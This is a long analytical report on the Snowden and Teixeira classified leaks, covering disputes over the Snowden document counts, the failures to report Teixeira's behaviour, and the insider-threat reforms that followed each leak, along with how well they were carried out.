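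Some reports blamed missing monitoring software instead. After Manning's leak, the White House had told intelligence agencies to install programs to detect unusual behaviour on classified computers. Current and former officials told Reuters that NSA had not installed the latest version in Hawaii by the time Snowden started his Booz Allen job there, mainly because the site's network connection could not comfortably handle it. An NSA spokeswoman declined to discuss the installation schedule. One of the officials said congressional committees had complained repeatedly about slow installation across the government.

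The Reuters report that the software was missing is plausible, but it explains less than it seems to. Reuters described the Booz Allen job as systems administration at a new building opened in January 2012. According to the House review, that job was an analyst's, and Snowden had spent the previous year at the older underground site nearby, where he did much of his copying. Nothing in the published review confirms or contradicts the claim that the software was missing. Even if NSA had installed it everywhere, someone would have had to define what counted as unusual for a man whose work was moving files. The software might have caught the download programs or the searches of colleagues' drives, but the volume of files he moved would have been a weak signal.

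The Committee thought that "relatively simple changes" would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether. It listed automatic detection of the malicious use of download tools, disabling removable media for staff who did not need it, and two-person control, which would require two authorised people for any transfer to such media. Automatic detection still requires somebody to distinguish malicious use from routine use. Two-person control avoids that problem, but the second person has to check the transfer rather than simply approve it. NSA adopted some of these measures after the leak and was still putting others in place in 2016.

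### What the figure of 1.5 million counts

The Committee said that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from the NSA's internal network and JWICS. It excluded another 374,000 that he had downloaded from an Army message system, because they were blank. Newsweek reported that officials first estimated the total at about 1.77 million.

Investigators had trouble distinguishing the files Snowden copied from those he or his software had only opened. After he retired, Alexander said that NSA had no accurate way of counting what Snowden took, only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded", which came to more than a million documents, as quoted by The Intercept (2014). Glenn Greenwald, who wrote the article and was one of the journalists to whom Snowden gave the files, called the higher figure a fabrication. In June 2014, James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, lowered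 his estimate of the loss. "We think that a lot of what he looked at, he couldn't pull down," he said in Lawrence Journal-World's *Snowden's impact being reassessed*, although he still considered the damage "profound".

Snowden says he took far fewer than 1.7 million documents. He told *Wired* that he had tried to leave clues showing investigators which files he had copied and which he had only touched, but that they had missed the clues, according to Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014). His lawyer, Ben Wizner, told The Intercept (2016) that the Committee's figure was "nonsensical".

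The intelligence agencies also sorted the documents differently for their own damage assessment. The first group was documents the press had disclosed. The second was documents that had not become public but that forensic analysis suggested Snowden would have collected along with the first. The published review redacts the description of a third group. By May 2016 the agencies had no plans to assess the damage from the second and third groups, which worried the Committee. The Defense Department did review all 1.5 million documents, out of caution. The emptywheel post *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank*, from a blog critical of the Committee, takes the agencies' choice as a sign that they did not believe adversaries had the rest. That is possible, but they may just have wanted to save effort.

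The same post argues more convincingly that the 374,000 blank documents show Snowden's software collected things he never meant to disclose, since he would have had no reason to leak empty pages. The blanks are equally good evidence that he copied indiscriminately and on a very large scale. The 1.5 million figure is best read as the government's estimate of what he could have taken, though the Committee stated it as fact and cited later NSA papers, still classified, that may support it. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of that total, or fewer than 1,500 files.

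### The argument about Snowden himself

Snowden told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave documents to journalists. The first article appeared on 5 June and revealed that NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. By then the government had little chance of getting the files back. Snowden went on to Moscow, where Russia granted him asylum, and he was still in Russia when the Committee finished its review.

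All 22 members of the House Intelligence Committee, from both parties, signed the review. They concluded that Snowden had caused "tremendous damage" and that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programmes unrelated to anyone's privacy. They called him a "serial exaggerator and fabricator". They also wrote to President Obama urging him not to pardon Snowden, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Adam Schiff, the committee's senior Democrat, said in a committee statement that whistleblowers deserve protection but that Snowden was not one, and that people who practise civil disobedience stay to face the consequences.

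Snowden has said that his breaking point was misleading testimony that Clapper gave Congress in March 2013. Part of the case against him is that his mass downloads began eight months earlier, a few weeks after a manager had rebuked him for copying a senior executive into an angry email about a faulty software update. This timing undercuts his account of the breaking point, but it cannot show that the rebuke was his motive.

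The Committee also found no evidence that Snowden had complained to any official about the legality or morality of surveillance, although he says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. It reported that none of his co-workers remembered him raising such concerns. But its review also mentions a co-worker from an earlier posting who recalled him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. Another co-worker, in Hawaii, remembered him having no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

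Whether official channels would have protected Snowden also depends on the law. The Committee pointed to a 1998 law that let contractors take classified complaints to Congress, and to a Defense Department regulation against retaliation. It conceded that the law itself did not explicitly prohibit reprisals. emptywheel's *Why Is HPSCI's Snowden Report So Inexcusably Shitty?* quotes Patrick Eddington, a critic of the Committee, who said it had blocked a 2012 attempt to extend whistleblower protections to intelligence contractors.

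Barton Gellman, who reported on the files for the *Washington Post*, answered the Committee's summary in a commentary for The Century Foundation, a think tank. He disclosed that he had received documents from Snowden and was writing a book about him. He examined six examples of Snowden's supposed lying and called four of them "egregiously false". The Committee had said that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but Gellman gave the diploma's number and date. The Committee had also said that Snowden left Army training with shin splints, not broken legs as he claimed. According to Gellman, Army records gave the diagnosis as stress fractures in both shins. Gellman accepted that Snowden had lied about the medical leave, and Snowden himself said, according to The Intercept, that he had perhaps been a pain to work with. The Committee's full review, published three months later,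 included a footnote saying that one of Snowden's associates claimed to have seen records of the diploma.

The most serious accusation against Snowden is that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he reached Moscow. The House Intelligence Committee listed this among the highlights of its review, and Snowden denies it. The published version of the review redacts most of the supporting evidence, so outsiders cannot judge the claim.

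### What changed in the law

Congress responded to the leak partly by tightening security through the intelligence authorisation acts for fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and their classified annexes. It required agencies to check cleared staff continuously and to share adverse information about them automatically. It also ordered two-person control for NSA's most privileged administrators. To address the gap in which the CIA's concern about Snowden had been lost in 2009, it told the Director of National Intelligence to add warnings to Scattered Castles as close to immediately as possible.

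The government also restricted some of the surveillance that Snowden had revealed. In January 2014 President Obama issued a directive that extended some privacy protections to foreigners. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law the NSA relied on did not authorise its bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. Snowden's defenders cite these changes as proof that the disclosures served the public. The Committee's summary did not discuss the changes, and Gellman complained about the omission.

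Gellman thought that the disclosures had done some harm but more good. He gave an example that is hard to classify as either. After he and a colleague reported that NSA was tapping the links that Google and Yahoo each used between their own data centres, the companies encrypted those links. NSA probably lost a source of foreign intelligence, and it now has to approach the companies through legal process.

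## Why did repeated warnings fail to stop Teixeira?

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard on Cape Cod. From early 2022 until March 2023, he shared classified intelligence on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. At first he posted typed text, and from about January 2023 he posted photographs of documents. Colleagues noticed four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023 that he was taking an interest in intelligence outside his job. His superiors ordered him to stop, but he continued.

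The main source on how Teixeira's unit handled the warnings is the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information*, which the Air Force released in December 2023. The inspector general left Teixeira's motives to the criminal investigators and looked at the people around him.

### A technician with a Top Secret login

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019, at 17, and received a TS-SCI clearance in June 2021. That October he began full-time federal duty at Otis Air National Guard Base as an IT specialist in the 102nd Intelligence Support Squadron. He maintained and repaired the classified workstations that other members of the wing used, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. Some of that work required a JWICS account, which also let him read the intelligence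 that agencies had put on that network.

His background check had turned up some negative information. The inspector general's summary gives no details, but the likely subject is well documented. In March 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about guns and Molotov cocktails and making racial threats, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), filed that April. He said he had been talking about a video game, which other students disputed. His lawyer said the school let him return within days, after a psychiatric evaluation. The local police thought the remarks serious enough to refuse him a firearms card. When he applied again in November 2020, he wrote to them that he now had a Top Secret clearance and had to watch what he said "both in public and in private", as Talwani (2023),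 in *United States v. Teixeira*, quoted him. (The decision on his TS-SCI clearance was still seven months away.)

The adjudicators weighed Teixeira's whole record and approved him. His remarks at school as a teenager were weak evidence that he would leak documents. But as was routine, the adjudicators told his wing only that he had been approved. The inspector general thought that if his unit had known about his past, Teixeira could have been considered for closer monitoring, and the unit might have acted faster on what it saw later.

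### "Know your why"

The squadron encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings, an effort it called "know your why". It reasoned that technicians would take more care of the classified networks if they understood what the networks were for. The inspector general called the briefings improper because they contained more highly classified information than a technician needed to understand the mission.

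They also made it harder to challenge a technician who was reading intelligence. If the unit invited him to hear about a war every week, a colleague who saw him reading about it on JWICS could not easily tell whether he was reading more than he should.

Some members of the unit believed that anyone with a TS-SCI clearance and a JWICS account was approved to look at anything they could find there. The Air Force Inspector General rejected this view, writing that IT specialists need access to a system but "do not require access to intelligence content or products to maintain the system."

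The written rules were partly to blame for the confusion. Most of them, like the 1995 executive order, left the person handing over information to judge whether the recipient needed to know it. The inspector general considered that insufficient when so much intelligence can be read on a screen without anyone handing it over. The rules for TS-SCI material also required readers to acquire only what was essential to their work, but few other security standards included such a duty. A duty on the reader is better than none, but it depends on the reader's honesty unless somebody checks.

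Teixeira then searched for classified material as an analyst would, and so far as the public record shows, he did not need an administrator's special rights to do it. A government audit found that he ran hundreds of searches on one agency's classified network, starting on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Talwani, he used them to open hundreds of documents and reports, many about the war.

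### Four incidents

In July or August 2022 somebody saw Teixeira viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody wrote anything down.

On 15 September a colleague saw Teixeira reading intelligence again and copying something onto a sticky note. He put the note in his pocket, according to a unit memo quoted in *Pentagon leak suspect had been warned over his 'concerning actions'* (Mallin and Date, 2023). Members of the unit confronted him and told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it. This time his supervisor and another member of the unit recorded the incident in a memo, and he was ordered to stop taking notes on classified intelligence and researching subjects he had no need to know about.

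The third incident happened in front of senior people at an intelligence briefing on 25 October. (*The Debrief's A Counterintelligence Nightmare*, which describes the unit's memos at length, dates the meeting to 20 October.) Teixeira asked very detailed questions and tried to answer some himself, using what seemed to be TS-SCI information. When the leaders asked how highly classified his information was, he replied that it was classified but also available from open sources. They did not believe it was public. A memo of 27 October recorded that he was "potentially ignoring" the September order, and his superiors again told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence and focus on his job.

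The same memo shows that his superiors also offered to train him for an intelligence job. He would have been an entry-level "fusion analyst", who judges the value and implications of intelligence that others have gathered, according to Reuters' *US military leak suspect got offer to bolster intelligence skills*. Teixeira declined. The job would have given him a legitimate reason to read what he was already reading, so his superiors probably didn't think he was a security risk when they offered it. They may have seen him as a bored technician with a talent for current affairs.

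On 30 January 2023 a master sergeant walking the operations floor saw Teixeira at a JWICS computer, looking at intelligence unrelated to his work. The unit recorded this in a third memo, dated 4 February. More senior members of the squadron's leadership now learned of three of the four incidents and discussed what to do. Security officials then received what the inspector general called "a substantially minimized version" of the concerns, without the memos. They opened no inquiry and left his access in place. Teixeira was still leaking in March when he completed his annual training on unauthorised disclosure, and he had also been leaking when he completed it the year before.

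### Why security officials heard so little

The inspector general concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report him to security officials and intentionally did not. The unit members who knew most about his behaviour had feared that those officials might "overreact".

That fear is understandable, though it was no excuse. An airman who loses his access to classified systems may lose his job, and as far as his colleagues knew, he had done nothing worse than read too much. The Air Force found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the disclosures, according to its *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. They knew that reporting him would cause trouble for a young man they worked with, and they could only imagine the danger of not reporting him. The reporting rule was supposed to spare them that choice.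 Under the rule, they were to pass on what they had seen and let someone with access to his background file and computer records decide what it meant. Instead they decided for themselves, and then gave security officials too little information to reach a different conclusion.

Not everyone in the wing understood the rule for reporting security incidents. Defense Department and Air Force instructions differed on who should be told, depending partly on the level of classification. Some members thought that telling a supervisor was enough, but it was not enough for TS-SCI material.

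The unit's place in the military bureaucracy also encouraged informal warnings. Because Teixeira was on federal rather than state duty, formal discipline had to go through the 201st Mission Support Squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. The military lawyer who supports that squadron said in a statement that it had a staff of seven, including him, and was responsible for 4,741 Air National Guard members around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice filed the statement in May 2023 with its second motion to keep Teixeira in custody. Some witnesses told the inspector general that going through Andrews slowed discipline. Supervisors could avoid that process by giving a verbal warning or writing a memo for the file, and some airmen collected several memos without ever facing formal discipline. Teixeira's three memos fit that pattern. Each ended with much the same instruction as the last,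 although they look like escalating warnings when prosecutors set them side by side.

Prompt reporting would have limited the leak without preventing it. If Teixeira began posting in February 2022, as the FBI estimated, he had been posting for about five months before anyone in the unit is known to have noticed what he was reading. But the sticky note incident came more than three months before he started to post photographs. If security officials had suspended his access in September, they would probably have kept the photographed documents off the internet. The inspector general estimated that a proper report could have shortened the leak by "several months".

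### What the computers recorded

The unit relied on colleagues' reports, although the classified networks also recorded Teixeira's activity. *emptywheel's The Investigation into Jack Teixeira (2023)* quotes an FBI affidavit in which one agency's logs show him opening a document about a day before another Discord user reposted its contents. A second agency could see his search terms. Investigators used these records after the leak became public, much as they had used the firewall logs in Manning's case.

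Teixeira should have been easier to detect than Snowden, whose copying looked like part of his job. Nobody expected an IT specialist at Otis to read reports on troop movements in Ukraine, so a simple comparison between his job and his searches would have raised questions. The Air Force's counter-insider-threat hub, which combines computer audits with personnel, medical and police records, could have made that comparison. But concerns normally reached the hub through the wing's own security office. The minimised account therefore stopped a local inquiry and also kept the case from the people best equipped to connect the memos to the logs.

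Teixeira's wing had nothing in place to show his commanders what he was printing. An unnamed Defense Department counterintelligence official told The Debrief that they should have known what he was opening and printing whenever he logged in, which may have been true in principle.

### The night shift

Teixeira worked nights on a three-person crew. When there was no intelligence mission, these three were the only people in a building where Top Secret material could be left out rather than locked in safes. Their main duties were to make sure the heating and air conditioning worked and to answer the telephones. One of them sometimes spent hours alone in another part of the building doing maintenance inspections.

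The Air Force Inspector General found no controls to monitor print jobs and no rules about what staff could print. Anyone on the night shift could have visited JWICS sites and printed many documents without being noticed. This does not show that Teixeira printed at night, but he did print documents and take them home.

A supervisor on the night shift might have deterred Teixeira from printing intelligence, but it is less clear that one would have stopped him from reading it. He had already read intelligence where colleagues could see him and shown off his knowledge at a briefing full of senior people, and nobody was prepared to take away his account.

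Inspectors who visited the wing after the leak found that poor security habits were widespread. They collected the views of 199 members, and 80 percent thought security training was ineffective. The wing delivered it on an annual training day along with many other compulsory subjects. Members described following one another through secure doors, leaving classified computers unlocked and trusting co-workers without checking what they were entitled to see. Before 2023 the wing's information-security programme did little of substance. Its leaders concentrated on processing clearances and granting access, which kept the work moving, and gave much less support to checking how people used that access.

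### From typed text to photographs

The FBI estimated that the leak began in February 2022, while the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts put the start in or around January. Teixeira at first rewrote or summarised what he had read. According to the inspector general, he later said he worried about being caught transcribing documents in the secure work centre, so he started taking them home to photograph. If the order against taking notes contributed to that worry, it may have pushed him towards a more damaging method, because photographs showed the documents' classification markings and readers no longer had to take his word for the contents.

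Teixeira's messages leave little doubt that he understood the orders. On 19 November 2022, less than a month after the second order, he wrote that "Knowing what happens more than pretty much anyone else is cool". In December he acknowledged that he was breaking the rules on unauthorised disclosure and said he did not care what he was allowed to share. He also invited other users to ask for intelligence about their own countries.

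Teixeira's lawyers described the audience as a small private online community and said there was no evidence that he intended the material to spread. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had posted on several Discord servers, one of which had at least 150 users, and some of the people he shared information with said they lived abroad. Whatever he intended, once others had copies, the documents spread to other social media sites and eventually to pro-Russian military bloggers, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). The documents included Russian and Ukrainian battlefield positions from February and March 2023 and American assessments of allied governments, according to WHYY's *Pentagon leak suspect was warned multiple times about mishandling of classified information*.

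In March Teixeira told the group he had decided to stop. On 6 April, as news organisations began to report the leak, he searched classified intelligence reporting for the word "leak" and asked other users to delete his messages. The FBI identified him using Discord's billing records and interviews with people from the chat group, according to PBS NewsHour's *Suspect in military documents leak appears in court* (2023). Agents arrested him at his mother's house on 13 April and found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster there. By September the government had still not recovered the documents he had printed.

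### Discipline, prison and a court-martial

Soon after the arrest, the Air Force took the wing's intelligence group off its mission and suspended two commanders, one from Teixeira's squadron and one from the detachment that handled administration for airmen on federal duty. Neither commander got the post back. From September 2023 the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, ranging from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the wing. Enrique Dovalo, who commanded the intelligence group, received administrative action over the group's culture and compliance with policy. Other units were still doing the group's work when the Air Force published the results that December.

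Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. On 12 November Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. She called it "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

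The Air Force then tried him by court-martial at Hanscom Air Force Base. On 13 March 2025 he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, admitting that he had destroyed his devices with a hammer and told a friend to delete messages. In return, prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders. The military judge gave him a dishonourable discharge and no further time in custody, according to West Hawaii Today's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to military obstruction charges* (2025). His lawyers had asked for leniency, citing a toxic culture at the base, poor training and a lack of supervision, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025). The inspector general's findings support much of their account, although he named Teixeira's deliberate actions as the primary cause.

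Teixeira apologised at his sentencing in November but defended the leak at his later court-martial. NBC Boston's *Leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty in military court, to be dishonorably discharged* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had been "exposing and correcting the lies" President Joe Biden had told Americans about the war in Ukraine. CBS News reported that he said his punishment was worth it if he had saved one American, Russian or Ukrainian life, and that he asked the Trump administration to reverse his convictions. The Justice Department held that he had leaked to impress anonymous friends and had done exceptionally grave damage to national security, putting American troops and allies at risk. His messages from the time fit the government's account of his motive better than his own, but they cannot show whether the public gained anything from seeing the documents.

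## Did the reforms after each leak work?

The government answered each leak with a round of reforms. It moved fastest to stop people copying files onto discs and drives, moved more slowly to detect misuse, and did least to limit how much a cleared person could read. It is hard to tell whether any of this prevented a leak. More than 99.9 percent of classified documents never leak, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks*, and mass leaks are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of good security. It is easier to find out whether agencies carried out the reforms they had promised, and whether the next leaker got past a reform or worked somewhere it had not yet reached.

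### After Manning: discs, smart cards and an executive order

The Defense Department's two internal studies of the leak both recommended making it impossible to take large amounts of data off SIPRNet. The department first considered how much this would disrupt units, which relied on discs for tasks such as loading data into weapons systems. It decided the disruption was acceptable if a small number of computers could still write to removable media. Takai and Ferguson told Congress that by March 2011 the department had disabled writing on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet machines.

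The department used the Host Based Security System, software that had not reached Iraq in Manning's time, on most of those machines. Where the software was still missing, technicians removed the disc drives or the programs that wrote to them. The exempt machines had stricter rules, such as requiring two people to make copies at designated kiosks.

This came only seven months after the Secretary of Defense ordered the studies, and it dealt directly with how Manning had carried files out, but it did not change what an analyst could read. The State Department made the bluntest cut in access when it took its cable database off SIPRNet in late 2010. Patrick Kennedy told the Senate committee that while the department was posting some 250,000 cables there, it had sent another 2.4 million, which WikiLeaks did not get, through other systems.

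The Defense Department had a subtler plan for controlling what people could read. It would give 500,000 SIPRNet users a smart card by the end of 2012, and by mid-2013 every web server on the network would require one. The card verifies the user's identity, so the network can link each document request to a named person. Later, software could use that person's role to determine whether to open the document, without anyone having set up an account or password in advance.

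Software could not limit access by role until somebody decided what each role should see, and Takai and Ferguson expected that decision to be harder than the technology. Until then, a card would identify an analyst reading about Iceland's banks, but the server would have no rule for blocking her.

President Barack Obama tried to deal with the wider problem through *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), issued on 7 October 2011. Each agency with a classified network had to name a senior official responsible for it, set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance every year. A new task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence had a year to write minimum standards that would bind the whole executive branch. The task force would also inspect agencies' programmes, so that the government did not have to rely on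 self-assessment.

Obama's order still required classified information to be "shared immediately with authorized users around the world", but it also required "sophisticated and vigilant means" of sharing it securely. It forbids the new programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The order provided no money of its own, since agencies were to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

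The White House issued the six standards in November 2012. They included monitoring what users did on classified networks and combining information about employees that different offices held. Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013, the same month that GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015) gives as the agencies' deadline to comply.

The Defense Department did not issue an insider-threat policy until September 2014. GAO examined six of its components, including three agencies that support combat forces, and found that only two had met all six standards by January 2015. All six components said they could monitor users, but the extent of their monitoring varied. Two monitored users closely across their networks, one did so only for a small trial group, and two others relied on a program that, according to the national task force, could not fully monitor what users did.

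GAO also found that three of the six components had worked out what normal activity looked like, which software needs as a comparison to detect unusual behaviour. A Defense Department team had recommended this in April 2000, in a report with 59 proposals for dealing with insiders. The six components are not a representative sample, but the department had clearly understood the problem a decade before Manning's leak and had still only partly solved it five years afterwards.

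By then officials had also decided that lower-risk organisations did not have to meet the standards as fully as others. This makes sense when money is limited, provided someone can tell which organisations are low-risk. Teixeira's unit, a support squadron on Cape Cod, might well have looked low-risk, although nothing public shows how officials would have classed it.

These reforms had not reached Snowden when he leaked. The ban on writing to discs applied to SIPRNet, but he copied files from NSA's own network and JWICS. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee still listed restrictions on removable media among the simple changes that would have hindered him. Reuters reported that monitoring software was also late, both at intelligence agencies generally and at Snowden's site in Hawaii. The agencies then missed a 1 October 2013 deadline to have it fully working and warned of more delays, according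 to a later Reuters report quoted in emptywheel's *The Spooks Will Never Have Their Software Self-Spying Working*.

So Snowden's case mostly shows late delivery. It also shows a gap in the design, because Executive Order 13587 contains nothing specific about administrators.

### After Snowden: watching the administrators

The White House turned its attention to administrators in February 2014. Lisa Monaco, the president's adviser on homeland security, sent agencies *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (2014), which listed tasks, most of them due by the end of that year. She wrote that officials had concluded technical fixes alone could not fully stop a determined insider.

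Agencies had to review everyone with privileged access, keep as few such users as they could, and give each only the rights the job required. An administrator who ran a database, for example, should not also manage encryption keys or move data onto removable media. They also had to store logs of administrators' actions where those administrators could not reach them, and have other staff examine the logs. Transfers from a classified network to removable media would need a second person's agreement, except for approved routines such as encrypted backups.

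Monaco's list also addressed who could read sensitive material. Agencies were to search the shared websites on their classified networks for particularly sensitive material and either remove it or restrict it to people who needed it. If the officials who spoke to NPR were right, Snowden had found his documents on such a site while doing this same work for NSA. The Director of National Intelligence was also to revise the rules so that reports with sensitive details came in less sensitive versions for wider audiences, much as the 9/11 Commission had proposed ten years earlier. Agencies had to do all this within their existing budgets.

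NSA had already begun its own programme, Secure the Net, in June 2013. The programme had 40 initiatives to tighten control of computers and data and to oversee staff more closely. NSA's director wanted them all finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

At Congress's request, auditors from the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) spent the first half of 2016 checking seven NSA initiatives on privileged access, chosen because they considered them the most important to NSA's security. They visited NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. According to DoD OIG's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), NSA had carried out two of the seven effectively and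 two partially, and had not effectively carried out the other three.

The two successes involved knowing who the administrators were. NSA had sorted them by task into tiers with different rights. It had also reviewed its administrators and removed privileged access from people who did not need it for their work.

NSA had made partial progress on two-person control of its data centres and machine rooms. Staff followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter, but DoD OIG auditors found server racks and other equipment unlocked in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. NSA had no guidance on managing the keys, and the auditors thought it did not supervise people closely enough once they were inside. Requiring two people at the door protects the equipment much less if one of them can then open any rack in the room.

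The other partial success was two-stage authentication, which requires administrators to prove their identity in at least two separate ways. NSA had started with its highest-risk administrators but had left some of them out, and officials said they had no formal process for choosing whom to include.

The three failures were more serious. NSA had not fully installed technology to monitor privileged users, had not reduced their number, and had not reduced the number of data transfer agents, the staff authorised to move data on removable media.

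NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users shows how an agency can complete a reform on paper. NSA did not know how many it had before the Snowden leak, and its officials told the auditors that they no longer had the spreadsheet once used to track them. In the summer of 2013, NSA withdrew privileged access from a large group of users and required them to reapply with a justification. It recorded the reduction as complete in July, while people were still applying. The auditors found that the number of privileged users then rose steadily until at least May 2016.

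Much the same happened with the data transfer agents. NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so officials guessed the total. In January 2014 they required everyone who wanted this authority to request it. NSA received fewer requests than the guessed total and counted the difference as a reduction. Over the next twelve months the number of approved agents increased. NSA's deputy chief information officer said the exercise was meant to overhaul the approval process and vet the agents, not to cut their number. That was useful, but NSA had reported the initiative to Congress as a reduction in the number of agents.

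The actual numbers are redacted in the published audit, so outsiders cannot judge whether the increases were large. The result shows that the figure of 34 completed initiatives was unreliable, because NSA had counted some partly finished work as complete. It does not mean that NSA failed at three-sevenths of the whole programme, since the auditors deliberately picked high-risk initiatives.

NSA agreed with all the recommendations but objected to the tone. Gregory Smithberger, its chief information officer, called the progress "a good news story" and wrote that no single measure could remove the danger from insiders. The auditors had written that NSA cared more about taking some action than about assessing risks and planning. NSA asked them to reword this and describe its approach as tactical and reactionary, given the urgency after the leak. The auditors accepted that description but kept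 their sentence. They also complained that NSA's plans for two-stage authentication and automated monitoring still did not cover all its administrators.

The public learned of the audit only in 2017, when the Defense Department released a redacted copy in response to a freedom-of-information request, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*.

Teixeira's leak is a poor test of Secure the Net, which was NSA's own programme and did not extend to an Air National Guard base. It is a better test of Monaco's list, which went to the whole Defense Department. Her two-person rule covered removable media and transfers to less secret networks, but not the paper that Teixeira carried home. She had also wanted to limit the most sensitive reports on shared sites to people with a need to know, yet Teixeira, an IT specialist, could open hundreds of documents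 about the war in Ukraine.

The limits on removable media may still have made Teixeira's leak smaller. Manning took hundreds of thousands of files and Snowden perhaps more than a million, while Teixeira exposed hundreds. Someone who has to print documents and carry them out will usually take fewer. But Teixeira was choosing items to impress a chat group and showed no interest in copying whole databases, so his leak might have been just as small if he had been able to copy files to a disc.

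### After Teixeira: the 2023 review

The Defense Department first responded on 17 April 2023, four days after Teixeira's arrest, with a memo that mostly repeated existing rules (Department of Defense, 2023). The department reminded its components to appoint Top Secret control officers and to record whenever anyone received, copied, sent or destroyed Top Secret information. It also told them to confirm the clearance and need to know of anyone who requested classified information, but Teixeira hadn't needed to request anything.

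A 45-day review followed, and on 30 June Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin issued a longer set of orders. ClearanceJobs reported that he wrote that the overwhelming majority of people with access to classified information were trustworthy. Most of his orders were to follow existing procedures more strictly, although a few were new.

Some of the orders concerned the rooms where people read intelligence. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Austin wanted every such room in a central tracking system, required military ones to meet the intelligence agencies' standards, and banned the use of personal or portable electronic devices inside. He also required every member of the department to belong to a security management office, to make somebody responsible for each cleared person. The device ban closes an obvious route for leaks, but Teixeira took his photographs at home. Top Secret control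 officers are more relevant to printed documents, provided they learn that somebody has printed one.

Austin also gave officials until 28 August 2023 to begin phased changes to how the department manages access to classified data. A senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the aim was to improve the rules and procedures on need to know. Officials said they wanted to balance security against getting "the right information to the right people at the right time", according to Joint Base San Antonio. Obama's 2011 order had called for the same balance.

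His most promising order was to set up a Joint Management Office for Insider Threat and Cyber Capabilities within 90 days. It would oversee the monitoring of users across military networks so that security officials would learn of unusual behavior. In all three cases, computers had recorded useful evidence that investigators examined only after the damage was done. An office that reads such records as they arrive could end a leak sooner, even when supervisors keep quiet, as Teixeira's did.

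The Air Force stressed that clearance levels and need to know were "fundamentally distinct", according to MeriTalk. It also promised to enforce need to know better for electronic files and to clarify duties to report worrying behaviour. When somebody changed posts, the old and new units would have to hand over responsibility for that person in the personnel security system.

The department had a large backlog of security work when it gave these orders. Between 2013 and 2023, its inspector general made 690 recommendations on cyber, physical, information and personnel security and on insider threats. In May 2023, 185 of them were still open (DoD OIG, 2023), though some of those were probably recent.

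Later audits have examined related subjects but have not directly tested Austin's orders. DoD OIG's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024) found incomplete inventories of the devices that staff use for classified work outside the office, and gaps in user training. It attributed these problems to managers being unprepared for the surge in demand when people began working from home in March 2020. GAO, in a report mainly about the dangers of publicly available data on military personnel, found that eight of ten defence components had not assessed threats in all the required areas, which included insider threats. Most had assessed only operations security, which concerns clues that an adversary could piece together about military plans.

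The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most background investigations, also inspects contractors that hold classified information. In fiscal 2025 it carried out more than 4,600 reviews and recorded 815 violations, according to *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026). Nearly 60 percent of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information turned up on an unclassified system. Most spills are presumably accidents, but they show that classified information regularly ends up where monitoring of classified networks cannot track it. Beyond the violations, 1,032 weaknesses were still open in September 2025. GAO also found that the agency was not using advanced analytical tools to spot trends across companies.

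None of this shows whether the new monitoring office would catch another leaker like Teixeira. To find out, an auditor would need to know how many users the office watches, how often it raises an alarm and how quickly somebody follows up, and the Defense Department has not published these figures.

### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting changes how often the government checks a person, but not what that person can open. It grew out of the reforms after Snowden, whose 2011 reinvestigation had missed so much. Monaco noted in her memo that three reviews had recommended the idea, including one prompted by a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. She gave the Director of National Intelligence until 30 September 2014 to start automated checks of government and commercial databases, beginning with the intelligence staff of eight departments and agencies. Software would flag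 anything above a set threshold of seriousness.

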